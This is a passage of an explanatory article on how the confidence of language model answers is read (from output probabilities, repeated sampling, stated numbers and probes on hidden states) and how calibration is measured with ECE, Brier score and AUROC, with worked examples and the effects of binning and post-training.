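# Calibration of Language Model Answers Read from Hidden States and from Generated Text

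## Calibration and the four ways to read a model's confidence

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she gives. If it rains on only half of her 70% days, she is overconfident at that level. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from Anthropic, applies the same definition to language models. The probability a model assigns to an outcome should match how often the outcome occurs, so the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time.

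Calibration describes a large set of answers, not a single answer. It also differs from accuracy and usefulness. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Software built on language models increasingly uses the model's confidence to decide what to do next. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) describes how a system may search for more information, call another tool or withhold an answer when confidence is low. Researchers can measure this confidence from the text a model generates, from the probabilities behind that text, or from the internal numbers that produce those probabilities, and the results often disagree.

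### From a question to an answer

The following question uses the lettered format that Kadavath and colleagues used: "Which city is the capital of Tanzania? (A) Dar es Salaam (B) Dodoma (C) Arusha (D) Mwanza. Answer:". The right answer is B, although Dar es Salaam is larger and better known.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, and in current models it usually has thousands of entries. Each layer makes two additions to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction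 in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

where ℓ is the number of the layer. The state at layer 20 is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the first 20 layers have added. At the colon after "Answer", it can carry information about Tanzania, about the four cities and about the need for a letter.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The program then draws one token from this distribution, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, or takes the most probable one. It appends that token to the text and repeats the computation for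 the next token. Someone who sees only the letter A in the output cannot tell whether it had a probability of 95% or 40%.

Models that share this design differ in their training and in how they arrive at an answer. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions, human preferences or rewards. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model generates before its final answer.

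### Four readings of one answer

Suppose that a post-trained model answers A, Dar es Salaam. All the numbers for this example are invented.

The option probability comes from the model's output distribution. For example, after "Answer:", the model gives the token A a probability of 0.72, B 0.056, C 0.016 and D 0.008. The remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens, such as "The", which would start a full sentence. Dividing the four values by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, so the confidence in A is 90%. The method suits multiple-choice questions because one token holds the whole answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes that in free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them.

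The answer frequency is the share of repeated runs that end in the same answer. If the model has to reply immediately with a letter, and sampling leaves its probabilities unaltered, this frequency only approximates the option probability. If the model reasons first, the frequency is a separate reading, because each chain of thought can take a different course. If 14 of 20 such runs end in A, five in B and one in C, the answer frequency of A is 70%. For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to group answers that differ only in wording. The share of runs that are *correct* is a related quantity. It is 25% in this example, and computing it requires knowing that the capital is Dodoma.

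Stated confidence is a number that the model writes. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, for example, Kim and Kang (2026) prompt a model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", and it writes "85%". These digits are ordinary generated tokens, and the computation doesn't copy the option probability into them. Kadavath and colleagues also use a method called P(True), in which they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of the token for "True". This method is mixed because the question is about confidence but the figure comes from the output probabilities.

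The fourth reading bypasses the output. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as its input and leaves the model itself unchanged. The usual form, which Kale writes out for answer correctness, is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if the hidden state has only three entries, h = (1.2, −0.5, 0.3), with weights w = (0.8, 1.0, −0.6) and b = −0.08, then w·h + b = 0.96 − 0.50 − 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.20. Since σ(0.20) is about 0.55, the probe's confidence in the model's answer is about 55%.

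The weights come from labelled answers. Researchers run the model on questions whose answers they know, store a hidden state for each one, mark each of the model's answers as right or wrong, and fit w and b so that the output predicts the mark. They differ on where to take the hidden state:

- Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, take it between the chain of thought and the answer, and fit their probe on 10,000 trivia questions.
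- Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, take it at the last token of the finished answer, in a middle layer.
- Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, combine the states from many positions, in the simplest case by averaging them.

A hidden state read before the answer reflects the question and any reasoning so far, while one read after it also reflects the letter the model produced.

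| Reading | Confidence in A (invented) | Access needed | Labelled answers needed to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | 90% | Output probabilities | No |
| Answer frequency | 70% | Text only, from repeated runs | No |
| Stated confidence | 85% | Text only | No |
| Probe | 55% | Hidden states | Yes, to train the probe |

The answer in this example is wrong, but a single wrong answer can't show that the probe is the best calibrated, even though it gave the lowest figure. If a reading is well calibrated, about ten of every hundred answers with 90% confidence should be wrong, and this could be one of the ten. To compare the readings, researchers need many questions and a summary measure such as expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence.

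### Access and labels

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can take all four readings. Customers who use a model through a company's API can only use what the company returns, which is often just text. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned output probabilities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, while several of OpenAI's GPT models, up to GPT-5.4, still did. Output probabilities were available for only two of the nine models covered in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026).

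Hidden states are even harder to get. Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on stated confidence, and trained probes only on open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues asked people to work alongside Claude Sonnet and Gemini, but ran their probes on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. The probe evidence therefore comes from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and applying it to the largest closed models is an extrapolation. The companies that own those models have the hidden states and could check whether the results hold.

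Answer frequency needs only text, but it increases computation by about a factor of ten, according to Xi and colleagues.

The four readings also differ in whether they need labeled answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) classes probabilities, agreement among samples and stated confidence as training-free, because a user can obtain them for a new question without an answer key. A probe must usually first be trained on answers marked correct or incorrect, although some methods find a probe by clustering hidden states without labels.

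Checking the calibration of any of the four readings requires labelled answers, and the same labels can be used to recalibrate the first three. For example, if answers with a stated confidence of 85% are right only 60% of the time, a simple function can map 85% to 60% from then on. A probe gets much the same correction during training, because the fitting procedure penalises probabilities that do not match the labels. A study that compares a trained probe with raw stated confidence has therefore used labels to improve only the probe.

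### Probes that judge and probes that choose

In the example, the model has already answered "Dar es Salaam". The probe estimates the chance that this answer is right, but it cannot replace the answer with a better one.

A probe can also choose among the options. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) show how one classifier can do both jobs. It takes the hidden state for a question together with a candidate answer and returns the probability that the candidate is correct. To make it choose, they apply it to each candidate and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. In the Tanzania example, suppose the probe gives 0.55 to Dar es Salaam, 0.66 to Dodoma, 0.08 to Arusha and 0.03 to Mwanza. These add up to 1.32 because each candidate is judged separately, and rescaling turns them into 42%, 50%, 6% and 2%. The choosing probe answers Dodoma with 50% confidence, whereas the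 judging probe gave 55% to the model's own answer, Dar es Salaam. Another design reads one hidden state after the question and has a separate output for each letter, so it doesn't have to be applied to each candidate.

A judging probe leaves the model's answers and their accuracy unchanged, so any change in calibration error comes from the confidence values. A choosing probe may give different answers, which changes accuracy as well as confidence, so a lower calibration error may partly reflect the new answers. A probe that chooses well also supports the stronger claim that the right option was recoverable from the hidden state when the text gave a wrong one. Even then, as Liu and colleagues caution, a successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe finds.

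### Three views of the disagreement

On one view, which Nakkiran and colleagues set out for confidence measured by answer frequency, a base model starts out calibrated because correcting any consistent overconfidence would have been an easy way to lower its prediction error in training. Reward-based post-training no longer pushes the model towards calibration, and a chain of thought leads to answers the model could not predict before it started reasoning, so its confidence drifts away from its accuracy.

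Xi and colleagues, Sarfati and colleagues, and Kale find that a model's hidden states contain information about whether its answer is right, which a simple probe can turn into a calibrated probability. This estimate is better than the number stated in the generated text, which does not express that information. Xi and colleagues argue that the stated number instead follows how readily the model commits to an answer.

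A third view is that much of the apparent gap comes from the comparison itself. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, probes learn from many labelled examples, while the model answers without any. Kim and Kang found that the prompt researchers use when reading an answer's probability can also change whether that probability or the stated confidence looks better.

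## How expected calibration error is measured on multiple-choice questions

Expected calibration error (ECE) suits multiple-choice tests because a program can check each letter against an answer key and mark thousands of answers without human judgement. When the confidence comes from option probabilities, the calculation has six steps:

1. Give the model each question and record the probability of each answer letter.
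2. Rescale these probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. Take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, and that probability as its confidence.
4. Mark the answer right or wrong.
5. Sort the answers into bins, which are groups with similar confidence.
6. Find the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers.

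In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this procedure to three families of open models with about 8 billion parameters. One of their tests is MMLU, which has 14,042 four-option questions on 57 subjects. For base models, they read the letter probabilities immediately after the question. Post-trained models usually write out some reasoning first, so the researchers let them finish, add a phrase that calls for the final letter, and read the probabilities there.

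Answer frequency, stated confidence and probes supply their own confidence values, and steps 4 to 6 are then the same.

### Rescaling over the options

Suppose a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and other tokens share the remaining 0.50. The four letter probabilities add up to 0.50, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The model's answer is A either way, but its confidence doubles from 30% to 60%. If such answers are right 60% of the time, the rescaled confidence is calibrated, while the raw confidence looks underconfident by 30 percentage points.

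He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, used raw letter probabilities and found this effect in base models from the Llama family. Without examples in the prompt, the models gave the letters little probability in total, because they tended not to start a reply with a letter. Five solved examples showed them the expected format, and their ECE fell. The paper splits a letter's probability into two factors:

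p(letter) = p(letter, given that the reply starts with a letter) × p(reply starts with a letter)

In the example, 0.30 = 0.60 × 0.50. Rescaling keeps the 0.60, which concerns the answer, and drops the 0.50, which concerns the format. This assumes that the model would have divided its answers the same way in replies that start with some other word.

One option can also correspond to several tokens, such as "A", "A.", "A)" and "a". Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* and added up the probabilities of such variants before rescaling. Without this step, a model that assigns more probability to "A." than to "A" would appear to give option A less probability than it does.

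### The formula and a worked example

With N answers in total and n_m answers in bin m, the formula is

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − mean confidence_m|

The table works through an invented test of 100 questions.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.0900 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 25 | 0.65 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
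| 0.4 to 0.5 | 15 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.11, so confidence differs from accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in every bin, so the ECE equals its overall mean confidence (0.80) minus its overall accuracy (0.69). Underconfident bins would also add to the ECE, because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap. ECE therefore measures the size of the error but not its direction, which researchers usually show in a reliability diagram that plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

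On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of 5,700 MMLU questions, Kong and colleagues measured ECEs of 0.02 to 0.05 for their three base models and 0.13 to 0.25 for the post-trained versions. Developers rarely publish such figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

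All these figures concern the top answer only. A stricter standard, all-option calibration, requires each option's probability to match how often that option is right. Among questions where a model gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, the second option should be right 20% of the time and each of the last two 10%. A model can meet the top-answer standard by being right on 60% of these questions, yet fail the stricter one because the other three options are each right about 13% of the time.

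A third version pools all the options, so each four-option question contributes four probabilities, which tends to give a smaller ECE. In the top bin of the example, the 60 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, an error of 0.15. The other three options share a probability of 0.05, but one of them is right 20% of the time, so each is off by 0.05 on average. The pooled error is (0.15 + 3 × 0.05) / 4 = 0.075, half the top-answer error for the same model outputs. ECEs from different versions are therefore not comparable.

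### Why ECE needs AUROC and the Brier score beside it

Now suppose the model reports a confidence of 0.69 for all 100 questions. All the answers fall into one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.69, so the ECE is 0 even though the confidence values do not distinguish the 69 right answers from the 31 wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can push its ECE towards zero this way.

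The problem is visible in the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 69 right and 31 wrong answers, which make 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs. For simplicity, we assign every answer the mean confidence of its bin. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,047 pairs and the two are tied in 780, so the AUROC is (1,047 + 390) / 2,139, or about 0.67. When every answer has a confidence of 0.69, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

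Conversely, AUROC does not measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all would leave it unchanged, even though well-calibrated values would become too low.

The Brier score responds to both. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. An answer with a confidence of 0.95 has a squared difference of 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning the expected score is best when the reported probability is the true one.

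| Confidence values for the same 100 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.65 and 0.45, as in the example | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.207 |
| 0.69 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.214 |
| 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, after recalibration | 0 | 0.67 | 0.192 |

The second and third rows have equally good ECE, and the first and third have equally good AUROC. Only the Brier score ranks the recalibrated values first and the constant last. The first row's Brier score is only slightly better than the second's, because overconfidence in the top bin cancels most of the improvement the model gets from ranking its answers. In real cases, overconfidence can outweigh that improvement. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B in Kong and colleagues' experiment answered 71% of MMLU-Redux questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.255, while a constant confidence of 0.71 would have scored about 0.206.

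The Brier score of a model's own answers does not measure how many of them are right. The base version of Qwen3 8B scored 0.123 on the same test and the post-trained version 0.136, although the post-trained version was right on 83% of the questions and the base version on 77%. Kong and colleagues therefore also subtract the accuracy from the Brier score. Lower is better for both measures, and the post-trained version scores better on the second, with −0.689 against −0.649 for the base version. Including accuracy matters for any method that changes the answers as well as the confidence, such as a probe that chooses among the options.

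### The case for measuring usefulness

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues argue in *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) that ECE is a poor guide to whether people can trust a model's answers. They imagine a model that is right half the time. An oracle that assigns confidence 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one has an ECE of 0, but so does a base-rate guesser that assigns 0.5 to every answer. A third estimator assigns 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. It separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, yet its ECE is 0.25, the worst of the three.

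They also object that ECE does not account for the stakes. Someone who acts on an answer only when confidence exceeds a threshold τ will set τ higher for a stock trade than for a literature summary. They derive τ from the benefit of using a right answer instead of rejecting it and the benefit of rejecting a wrong answer instead of using it. If the second benefit is nine times the first, τ is 9 / (1 + 9) = 0.9.

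Their own measure, EURO (expected utility renormalized by the oracle), counts the good decisions at a given threshold and divides by what an oracle would achieve:

EURO(τ) = [(1 − τ) × right answers used + τ × wrong answers rejected] / [(1 − τ) × all right answers + τ × all wrong answers]

The result runs from 0 to 1. Averaging it over all thresholds gives the area under the EURO curve. The oracle scores 1 and the base-rate guesser 0.75. The estimator with values of 0.75 and 0.25 scores about 0.94 by the same formula.

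In the 100-question example, poor ranking lowers utility at τ = 0.7 and poor calibration lowers it at τ = 0.9. At τ = 0.7, a user relying on the original confidence values accepts the 60 answers in the top bin, for a EURO of 0.65, while a user relying on the constant 0.69 rejects everything, for a EURO of 0.51. At τ = 0.9, a user relying on the original values still accepts those 60 answers, although only 80% of them are right, and EURO is 0.63. With either the constant or the recalibrated values, the user rejects everything, which is the better policy at this threshold, and EURO is 0.80.

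The objection is a good reason not to use ECE alone, but it does not show that ECE measures calibration wrongly. A confidence of 0.75 in answers that are always right is miscalibrated, and 0.25 is the correct size of the error. A few labelled answers would be enough to map 0.75 to 1 and 0.25 to 0, but no recalibration could make a constant confidence informative. EURO also has a drawback, because the user must either choose a threshold or accept an average that weights all thresholds equally, and a base-rate guesser already gets 0.75 on that average.

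### How the choice of bins changes the result

Most studies use 10 or 15 bins of equal width. Kong and colleagues use 10, and place an answer with a confidence of 0.90 in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 and one with 0.91 in the next. Empty bins do not affect the calibration error.

With four options, the rescaled probabilities add up to one, so the highest is at least 0.25. The bins from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2 are therefore always empty, and the bin from 0.2 to 0.3 only contains answers with probabilities of 0.25 or more. A probe that estimates whether the model's answer is correct can return a lower value, such as 0.05, so a comparison of its ECE with that of option probabilities may involve different sets of bins.

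Models often give most of their answers very high confidence, which leaves few answers in the lower bins. To avoid this, researchers can sort the answers by confidence and divide them into equal-size bins, each with the same number of answers. Every bin then has enough answers for a reasonable estimate of accuracy, but a bin can cover a wide range of confidence values where answers are sparse.

Wide bins can hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 72% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 98% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin's gap is zero even though each half is off by 0.10. Splitting a bin can therefore raise the measured ECE but never lower it.

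Stated confidence is especially sensitive to the choice of bins, because models write only a few different numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for its confidence in its answers to 1,000 MMLU questions. It wrote 95 for 41% of them, and its three most common values covered 83%. Small changes to the bins can therefore move hundreds of answers. For example, answers at 95 and 100 share a bin when there are ten equal-width bins, but can fall into different bins when there are twenty.

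| Binning method | ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 10 bins of equal width | 0.082 |
| 15 bins of equal width | 0.095 |
| 20 bins of equal width | 0.102 |
| 10 bins of equal size | 0.051 |

Dai and Wang write that the ECE differs by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but the values they list differ by 24%, and the paper does not explain the mismatch. Equal-size bins reduce the ECE by more than a third, so the type of bin matters more than the number of bins whether the difference is 13% or 24%. The answers and confidence values are identical in all four rows.

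Comparisons of ECE within one study are more reliable than absolute values. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, GPT-5.2's ECE was lower whether they used 10, 15 or 20 bins. An ECE difference of 0.03 between two papers that use different bins is weak evidence that the models differ in calibration.

Some researchers choose the number of bins automatically. Moore and colleagues use ECESweep, which increases the number of bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. A dip in accuracy suggests that the bins have become small enough for noise to dominate.

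### Why a perfect model has an ECE above zero

Even with a sensible choice of bins, ECE is usually too high for a well-calibrated model. Suppose a bin holds 100 answers, all with a confidence of 0.70, and each really has a 70% chance of being right. The number of right answers will rarely be exactly 70. It may be 66 or 73, and the formula counts either result as an error. The expected size of this accidental gap is approximately

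√(2/π × p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of answers in the bin. With p = 0.70 and n = 100, the result is about 0.037. More bins of the same kind do not average it away, because absolute values can't cancel. As *V-ECE* (2026) notes, the usual estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, since noise in each bin's accuracy inflates it.

By the same formula, halving the accidental gap takes four times as many answers, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1,340 per bin. When ECE is calculated separately for each MMLU subject, there are only about 250 questions per subject on average. Spread evenly over ten bins, that is about 25 per bin, which gives an accidental gap of about 0.07 at 70% accuracy.

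More accurate models get a smaller penalty, so the more accurate of two perfectly calibrated models will tend to look better calibrated. At 95% accuracy, 100 answers per bin produce an accidental gap of only 0.017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives a similar result for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, showing that the bias falls as accuracy rises above 50%.

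Noise raises ECE, while errors that cancel within wide bins lower it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that, with a limited number of answers, the binned estimate can be above or below the true value, and that adding bins does not always improve it. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive bounds on the bias for both equal-width and equal-size bins, then use them to find the number of bins that minimizes the bias. Kong and colleagues draw on this work in one of their checks, setting the number of bins to the cube root of the number of answers, rounded down. That gives 10 bins for 1,221 answers and 24 for the full MMLU test.

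*V-ECE* instead splits the answers into two parts, learns how to correct the confidence scores on one part, and estimates calibration error by how much the correction helps on the other. A poor correction can only lower this estimate, so the method tends to underestimate calibration error, which ordinary ECE tends to overestimate.

Smoothed ECE does not use bins. To estimate accuracy at a confidence of 0.90, for example, it takes a weighted average over all the answers, with weights that fall off along a bell curve as confidence moves away from 0.90. It does the same across the whole confidence range and averages the gaps between the smoothed accuracy and the confidence. Answers at 0.899 and 0.901 then count almost equally instead of falling on opposite sides of a bin boundary. The width of the curve has the same role as the bin width, and the method sets it automatically from the data.

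Subramani and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always predicts the base rate still gets an ECE of 0 after smoothing. In their MMLU results, averaged over six models, a kernel-regression baseline and a probe from their ACUTE method both had a smoothed ECE of 0.07, but the area under the EURO curve was 0.79 for the baseline and 0.83 for the probe.

Large differences in ECE remain under all these choices. Kong and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples of questions to find how many were needed for a base model to reliably have a lower ECE than its post-trained version. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, fewer than 200 were enough on average. The ninth, where the two ECEs were only about 0.03 apart, needed 750. Their method for recalibrating post-trained models also improved calibration under every type of binning they tried and under smoothed ECE. A gap of 0.10 between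 two readings of one model on the same questions is therefore unlikely to come from binning or noise alone, but a gap of 0.02 on a test of about a thousand questions may well.

### When the listed options hold almost no probability

Choosing a measure carefully does not correct wrong confidence values. Rescaling the probabilities of the answer letters so that they add up to one can produce such values, because it discards how much probability the letters had in total. For example, letter probabilities of 0.0003, 0.0001, 0.00005 and 0.00005 become 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, even though the model would almost certainly have written something else.

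*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this. The prompt quotes a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asks how many of a hundred readers would answer correctly if given only a short note about the passage, and allows the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Several models started by answering the quoted question. In one case, Qwen3 4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1, and the five allowed numbers a total of about 5 × 10⁻¹². The rescaled forecast looked normal, but across three Qwen3 models such forecasts predicted whether a reader would be right no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.49.

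When the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the model put most of its probability on the permitted numbers. The AUROC rose to 0.62, and the Brier score improved from 0.475 to 0.254. The change made the program read the intended forecast, but that forecast was still poor, since a constant forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.250.

Low probability on the listed options is a warning sign, but the rescaled values may still be useful. Guo and colleagues also examined P(True), a method that asks a model whether a proposed answer is true, as implemented in lm-polygraph, an open-source library for measuring model uncertainty. The library reads the probability of the word "True" at a point where Qwen3 models were about to write a letter. This probability had an AUROC of 0.50 on MMLU. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same point raised the AUROC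 to 0.66, even though both probabilities were tiny. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the same change raised it from 0.47 to 0.86. Rescaling helped here but failed in the forecasting task, a difference that could be found only by comparing the results with the correct answers.

Tokenization can cause a similar failure. If every option begins with the same token, their first tokens can't distinguish them. For one widely used rating prompt, adding a space before each option raised the options' share of the probability on Qwen3 4B from about 0.00001 to 0.99. But all five options then began with the same space token, so the program gave them identical scores.

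Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the options before rescaling, the single most probable token, and the text the model writes when allowed to continue. The options' first tokens should also differ in the exact prompt used, and all these checks should be repeated whenever the prompt changes. They require the model's token probabilities, so they can't be run on models that return only text.

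## Why sampling, reasoning and reinforcement learning distort confidence

The option probabilities of many post-trained models are too high, even when researchers read the right tokens and have enough questions. One explanation is that next-token training gives a base model calibrated probabilities, which later move away from its accuracy because of training on rewards, reasoning before the answer, and some sampling methods.

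Suppose a test contains 1,000 questions, and the right answer is A on 700 of them and B on 300. If nothing a model has learned distinguishes the two kinds, the calibrated confidence in A is 70% on every question.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

Next-token training minimises cross-entropy. For each token, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives A a probability of p and B the rest, its average loss on the 1,000 questions is

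loss(p) = −0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at exactly p = 0.70, the calibrated value, where it is 0.611. It is 0.633 at p = 0.60 and 0.765 at p = 0.90. At p = 0.99 it reaches 1.389, because the loss is very large on the 300 questions where B is right.

That does not show that a real model reaches the minimum, or that the same holds in free text, where one answer has many wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues argue for both. They treat all wordings of an answer as one class, and a lettered multiple-choice question is the special case in which each class is a single token.

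Their argument begins with a miscalibrated model. Suppose that on some group of questions its top answer has a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by a constant e^w, then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to one, would lower the loss. With w = −0.44, the 70% becomes 60%. If all the other answers count as one class, the loss falls from 0.696 to 0.673. Training a base model consists of making changes that lower this loss, so training should already have made this simple change.

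The general result follows from the slope of the loss. At w = 0, the slope is

slope = confidence − accuracy

If the model's accuracy at a given confidence level equals that confidence, the slope of the loss is zero before any adjustment, and because the loss curve is convex, no adjustment of any size lowers the loss. If they differ, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers it. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence level can lower its loss on that set.

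Nakkiran and colleagues also prove a version for nearly calibrated models. For cross-entropy, it implies that a calibration error of e leaves at least 2e² of avoidable loss per question. That minimum is 0.02 for an error of 0.10, but only 0.0008 for an error of 0.02. Training therefore puts much more pressure on large errors than on small ones.

### What the model must be able to predict

A language model can't adjust a whole answer at once, because it produces one token at a time. To change the probability of the final answer, it has to change the probabilities of the tokens that lead there:

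new probability of a token ∝ old probability × [1 + (e^w − 1) × g]

Here g is the chance that the reply will end in the top answer if it continues with that token. For example, if a model answers "Dar es Salaam" to the question about Tanzania's capital with an overall probability of 70%, and the adjustment should lower this to 60%, then e^w is 0.643.

| First token | Old probability | g | Factor | New probability after rescaling |
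|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dar" | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| "Dodoma" | 0.15 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.20 |

"The" keeps its probability because replies that start with it end in "Dar es Salaam" as often as replies do overall. The model makes the rest of the adjustment later, when it names the city.

To make this adjustment, the model must estimate g before it writes anything. This requires predicting which answers it is likely to give, but not which one is right. A model can plausibly do this for a short factual question. In a maths problem with many steps, it usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through them, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail there.

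Only part of the argument is proved:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence level lowers its loss | Proved |
| A base model has already made every such adjustment that is easy to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker result from earlier work |
| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution of answers | Conjectured, with a proof that a small added circuit could compute them from the values of g |

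The proof in the last row shows that a simple computation exists, but not that training finds it. The theory covers only the top answer. Calibrating the probability of every possible answer would take a family of adjustments too large to learn from a limited number of examples. The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, may not meet this condition, so a base model could be miscalibrated on it without contradicting the theory.

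### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of maths problems (the grade-school GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They included five solved examples in each prompt and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, on the maths sets only, a chain of thought.

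The confidence for each question was the fraction of 50 sampled replies that gave the most common answer. Calibration was measured with smoothed ECE.

| Model | Short phrase or sentence | Chain of thought, maths only |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often miscalibrated, mostly overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

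The results for base models are the strongest evidence for the theory. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and calibration error showed no relation to accuracy. On the same maths questions, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately and miscalibrated when they reasoned first, so the maths itself did not cause the miscalibration. The results for post-trained models are a weaker test, because the theory neither predicts calibration after reward training nor rules it out.

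A further experiment tested whether the ability to predict one's own answers goes with calibration. The researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to give immediately the answers the model would normally reach. For chain-of-thought prompts, the add-on had to predict the answers without working through the reasoning. Across 15 combinations of model and answer style, models were well calibrated where the add-on predicted their answers well. But the poor predictions came from the chain-of-thought prompts and from the smallest model writing full sentences, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between answering with and without reasoning.

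The theory may also explain why image classifiers, which train on the same kind of loss, are sometimes badly overconfident. Their developers often keep training for higher accuracy after the loss on new images has started to rise. Developers of language models closely watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises.

### Sampling and temperature

Once a model has calibrated probabilities, the program still has to pick an answer. If it always picks the most probable one, it answers A on all 1,000 questions in the example and is right on 70%. If it samples, it answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and its accuracy is

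0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

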